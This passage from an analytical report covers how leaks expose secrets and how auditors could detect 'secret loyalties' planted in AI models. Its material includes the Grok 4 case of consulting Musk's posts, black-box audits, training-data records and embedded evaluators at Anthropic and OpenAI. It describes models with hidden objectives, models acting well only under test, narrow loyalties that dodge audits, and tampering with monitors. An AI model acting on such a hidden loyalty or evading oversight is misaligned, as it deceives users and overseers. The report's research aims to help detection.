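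These rates are low mainly because the headcounts are high. The 30,000 were the entire staff of the National Security Agency, most of whom probably knew little about PRISM. Grimes chose such high figures to avoid exaggerating the risk of a leak. In the FBI case, he notes that only 28 agents worked on the hair analysis that became notorious. If only those 28 had known, the rate would have been about 0.44 per cent, 18 times his estimate.

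The choice of rate matters a great deal, as these chances of keeping a secret for ten years show.

| Yearly chance that each person talks | 2 insiders | 20 insiders | 200 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM, all staff) | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |
| 0.025% (FBI, 500 people) | over 99% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.44% (FBI, 28 people) | 92% | 42% | under 0.1% |
| 1% (illustration) | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |

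Grimes wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, and his lowest rate is high enough for that. Even at that rate, no more than 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with a risk of exposure below 5 per cent. But two people would probably keep a secret at every rate in the table. Grimes thought that secrets last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet.

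His formula differs slightly from the one above because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year. With 20 insiders and a q of 1 per cent, it gives the secret a 16 per cent chance of lasting ten years instead of 13 per cent.

On the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016), in *Reader Comments*, sharply criticized both the equations in Grimes's paper and the numbers he put into them. One fault is that when Grimes models a single event whose conspirators gradually die off, the chance that the secret has come out rises to 38 per cent after 29 years and then falls. This is impossible, because a secret that came out in year 29 is still out in year 40. The fault does not affect his figures for groups of constant size, and his later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids it by adding up the risk over time.

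For hidden commitments, the assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Both papers treat each leak as a separate random event, and Grimes acknowledged in 2016 that he had left out people's motives and their effects on one another. Suppose that in half of all groups nobody ever talks, perhaps because everyone is devoted to the leader or afraid of him, while in the other half each member has a 2 per cent chance of talking each year. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a secret shared by 20 people lasts ten years rises from 13 to 51 per cent. For two people, it rises only from 82 to 83 per cent. An observer therefore learns less from counting insiders when the owner chose them for their loyalty.

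Another difficulty is that all three secrets came out. Grimes accepted that this might make his rates too high, although he thought his generous headcounts more than offset it. Nobody can check this against secrets that haven't come out.

The formula also leaves out that a leak ends a secret only if somebody listens. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's tests, first spent about five years writing hundreds of letters to superiors who ignored him. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but it did not become a scandal until 1972. An employee who claims that a model is secretly loyal to the chief executive may likewise not be believed, and some such claims will be false. The claim is most useful if the employee can say which model to test and what to ask it.

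### Behaviour

In July 2025, users began to report that Grok 4, when asked for an opinion, first looked up Elon Musk's. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reports testing this two days after xAI released the model. He paid $22.50 for a month's access and asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. On his first attempt, Grok searched X, Musk's social network, for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. According to The Decoder (2025), several other users replicated the behaviour, and it also appeared with questions about abortion and American immigration.

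Within days xAI published an explanation, which Willison reposted. According to xAI, when somebody asked the model for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and then looked for statements by xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company". xAI changed the model's standing instructions, published the change, and told users it was also working on a fix to the model itself.

Finding the behaviour did not require an auditor or whistleblower, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Anybody could buy access, ordinary political questions triggered the behaviour, users could see the search, and Musk was the obvious suspect. Someone deliberately planting a loyalty would try to avoid all of these conditions. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* suggests that public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, but that secret ones require technical methods.

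To find a better-hidden loyalty, an auditor has to create situations in which the model would act on it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* proposes listing likely principals, testing the model in scenarios where their interests are at stake, and comparing the results with matched controls, which are similar scenarios about somebody else. Without controls, a model that flatters every politician would look loyal to whichever one the auditor tested.

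Suppose the auditor lists 40 principals and 50 scenarios, and runs each combination 20 times with the principal and 20 times with a control. An automated auditor can manage the resulting 80,000 conversations, and it needs only 2,000 if it already knows which principal to suspect. But the effort is wasted if the right scenario is not among the 50.

Detection also depends on how often the loyalty affects behaviour. If it affects one conversation in 100, an auditor who samples 1,000 conversations at random will almost certainly see an example. If it affects one in 10,000, the auditor has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one, and must still recognise it. A loyalty that leads an AI to help its principal at every opportunity is therefore easier to catch, other things being equal, than one that takes effect only in a rare situation.

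This may explain why two sources seem to disagree about how well such tests work. Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) suggests that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty today but might fail as models get better at keeping secrets. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that such audits detected little unless the auditors knew the principal, while inspecting the training data worked better. The note may still be right that black-box audits can catch broad loyalties.

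A capable model may also realise it is being tested and behave well until the test is over. Even without deception, good behaviour in a test is limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to ensure that results "tell us much outside of the specific settings" of the test.

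Monitoring a model at work avoids some of these problems because the situations are real. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, robust monitoring could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. However, the monitor is usually another AI system, and someone who can tamper with the model's training may also be able to tamper with the monitor.

### Training data and other records

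An auditor can learn things from records that a model's behaviour doesn't reveal. If somebody planted a loyalty, the records may contain an instruction, a batch of unusual training data, or a gap where either used to be. An auditor with access to the model can also examine its internal workings.

Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether such access helps. Some teams trained models to have hidden objectives, and other teams, with varying degrees of access, tried to discover them. According to Lamerton and Roger's summary, methods that examine a model's internal workings could recover the objectives, but asking the model never succeeded under realistic conditions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* instead describes the results of direct questioning as mixed. Either way, the exercise suggests that auditors should not rely on a model to reveal its hidden objective when asked.

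Auditors who look inside a model for a secret loyalty are checking whether it gives one person or organisation a special role in its decisions. Such a role is hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge. Any model trained on the news contains a lot of information about the American president, and it will take his wishes into account when somebody asks for help with a letter to him. The auditor has to show that the president's wishes also affect the model's work when they should be irrelevant. Researchers still have to find out how well existing detection methods, many of them developed for other kinds of tampering, work on secret loyalties.

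The Forethought note describes three precautions a company could take. It could stop anyone from replacing a widely used model, audit each finished model, and keep a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The note's author suspects that leading companies currently do only the audits. If so, a clean result would show only that the audited model was clean, and customers might be using a different one.

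The record of training data has to be complete, because inspectors cannot find a suspicious document that is missing from it. It also has to be tamper-proof, because the people who planted the loyalty may have access to it. According to the note, auditing without such a record is likely to prove inadequate eventually, but companies will probably keep one by the time secret loyalties could be catastrophic, since advanced AI could do much of the engineering.

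Even with a full record, most of the documents that an automated reader flags may be harmless. Suppose that 1,000 documents out of ten million are part of an attempt to plant a loyalty, and that the reader flags half of them, along with one in every 1,000 harmless documents. It will flag about 500 planted documents and 10,000 harmless ones, so people would have to read about 21 flagged documents to find each planted one. This is tedious but feasible, and inspectors can start an investigation without finding every planted document.

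Detection is harder when no single training document looks suspicious. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that a model can pick up traits from data that appear innocuous, so inspectors need to know where the data came from and who approved it, as well as what it contains. Those facts are in the company's files, and outsiders can rarely get them unless the company, a court or a whistleblower provides them.

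### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access that employees have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says these "embedded" evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

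Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI and will publish its risk assessments. SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators. Anthropic's criteria for independence include owning no shares in the company being evaluated. Accenture's independence is still open to question, because it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

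On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, each of which has a different task. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI, describes the agreements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, which quotes the announcement, reports that evaluators may see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved partway through training).

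| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their safeguards, using selected models, checkpoints and training data | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; the scope of a second assessment is unsettled |
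| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls far short of an employee's. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

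Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it just because a finding is unfavourable.

These limits matter particularly for secret loyalties. Apollo is investigating whether models work against their developers' intentions, but a model loyal to a chief executive might be doing what the most powerful person at the developer intended. Evaluators could still discover the loyalty from the training data, unless the executive also controlled which data they saw.

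The public then depends on what evaluators are allowed to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over this, according to people familiar with the talks. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions, and says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI says that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

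In a separate project, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but argues that the details could help others speed up.

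Such limits make a clean report weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the evaluator's access covers the right model, a 60 per cent chance that it then finds the loyalty, and a 90 per cent chance that it can tell the public. The chance of public detection is then 27 per cent, and a clean report would lower an observer's suspicion only from 20 per cent to about 15. If the evaluator could examine every model, the same report would lower it to about 10.

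Readers can make this adjustment only if they know what the evaluator could not see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore treats the evaluator's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

### Which commitments are easiest to detect?

The ranking below is this report's judgement, and no study has tested it. The owner's incentive matters most, because an owner who wants people to believe in a commitment will help them check it. The number of insiders comes next. Physical footprint matters least, because observers can see a machine without understanding its purpose.

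A commitment can also move down the ranking, for example if automation reduces the number of people needed to plant a loyalty.

| Commitment, from easiest to hardest to detect | Owner's incentive | Insiders | Physical footprint | Likely detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced deterrent | Prove it | Many | Large | Very high |
| Entrenchment that officials enforce | Publish the rule | Many | Usually small | Very high |
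| Entrenching term in a public contract | Disclose it, but not draw attention to it | Few | None | High for anyone who reads the contract |
| Secret retaliation system | Mixed | Many | Large | Medium; observers may see the hardware years before they understand it |
| Clandestine military capability | Hide the method | Limited | Varies | Medium for its existence, low for its method |
| Secret orders delegating authority to retaliate | Mixed | Several | Almost none | Low to medium, mainly through leaks |
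| Broad secret loyalty in a public model | Hide it | Several at present | None of its own | Low to medium, with many chances to observe it |
| Narrow secret loyalty in a public model | Hide it | Few | None of its own | Low without the training data or a known suspect |
| Secret loyalty passed on by automated research inside a company | Hide it | One or two | None of its own | Very low without independent access |
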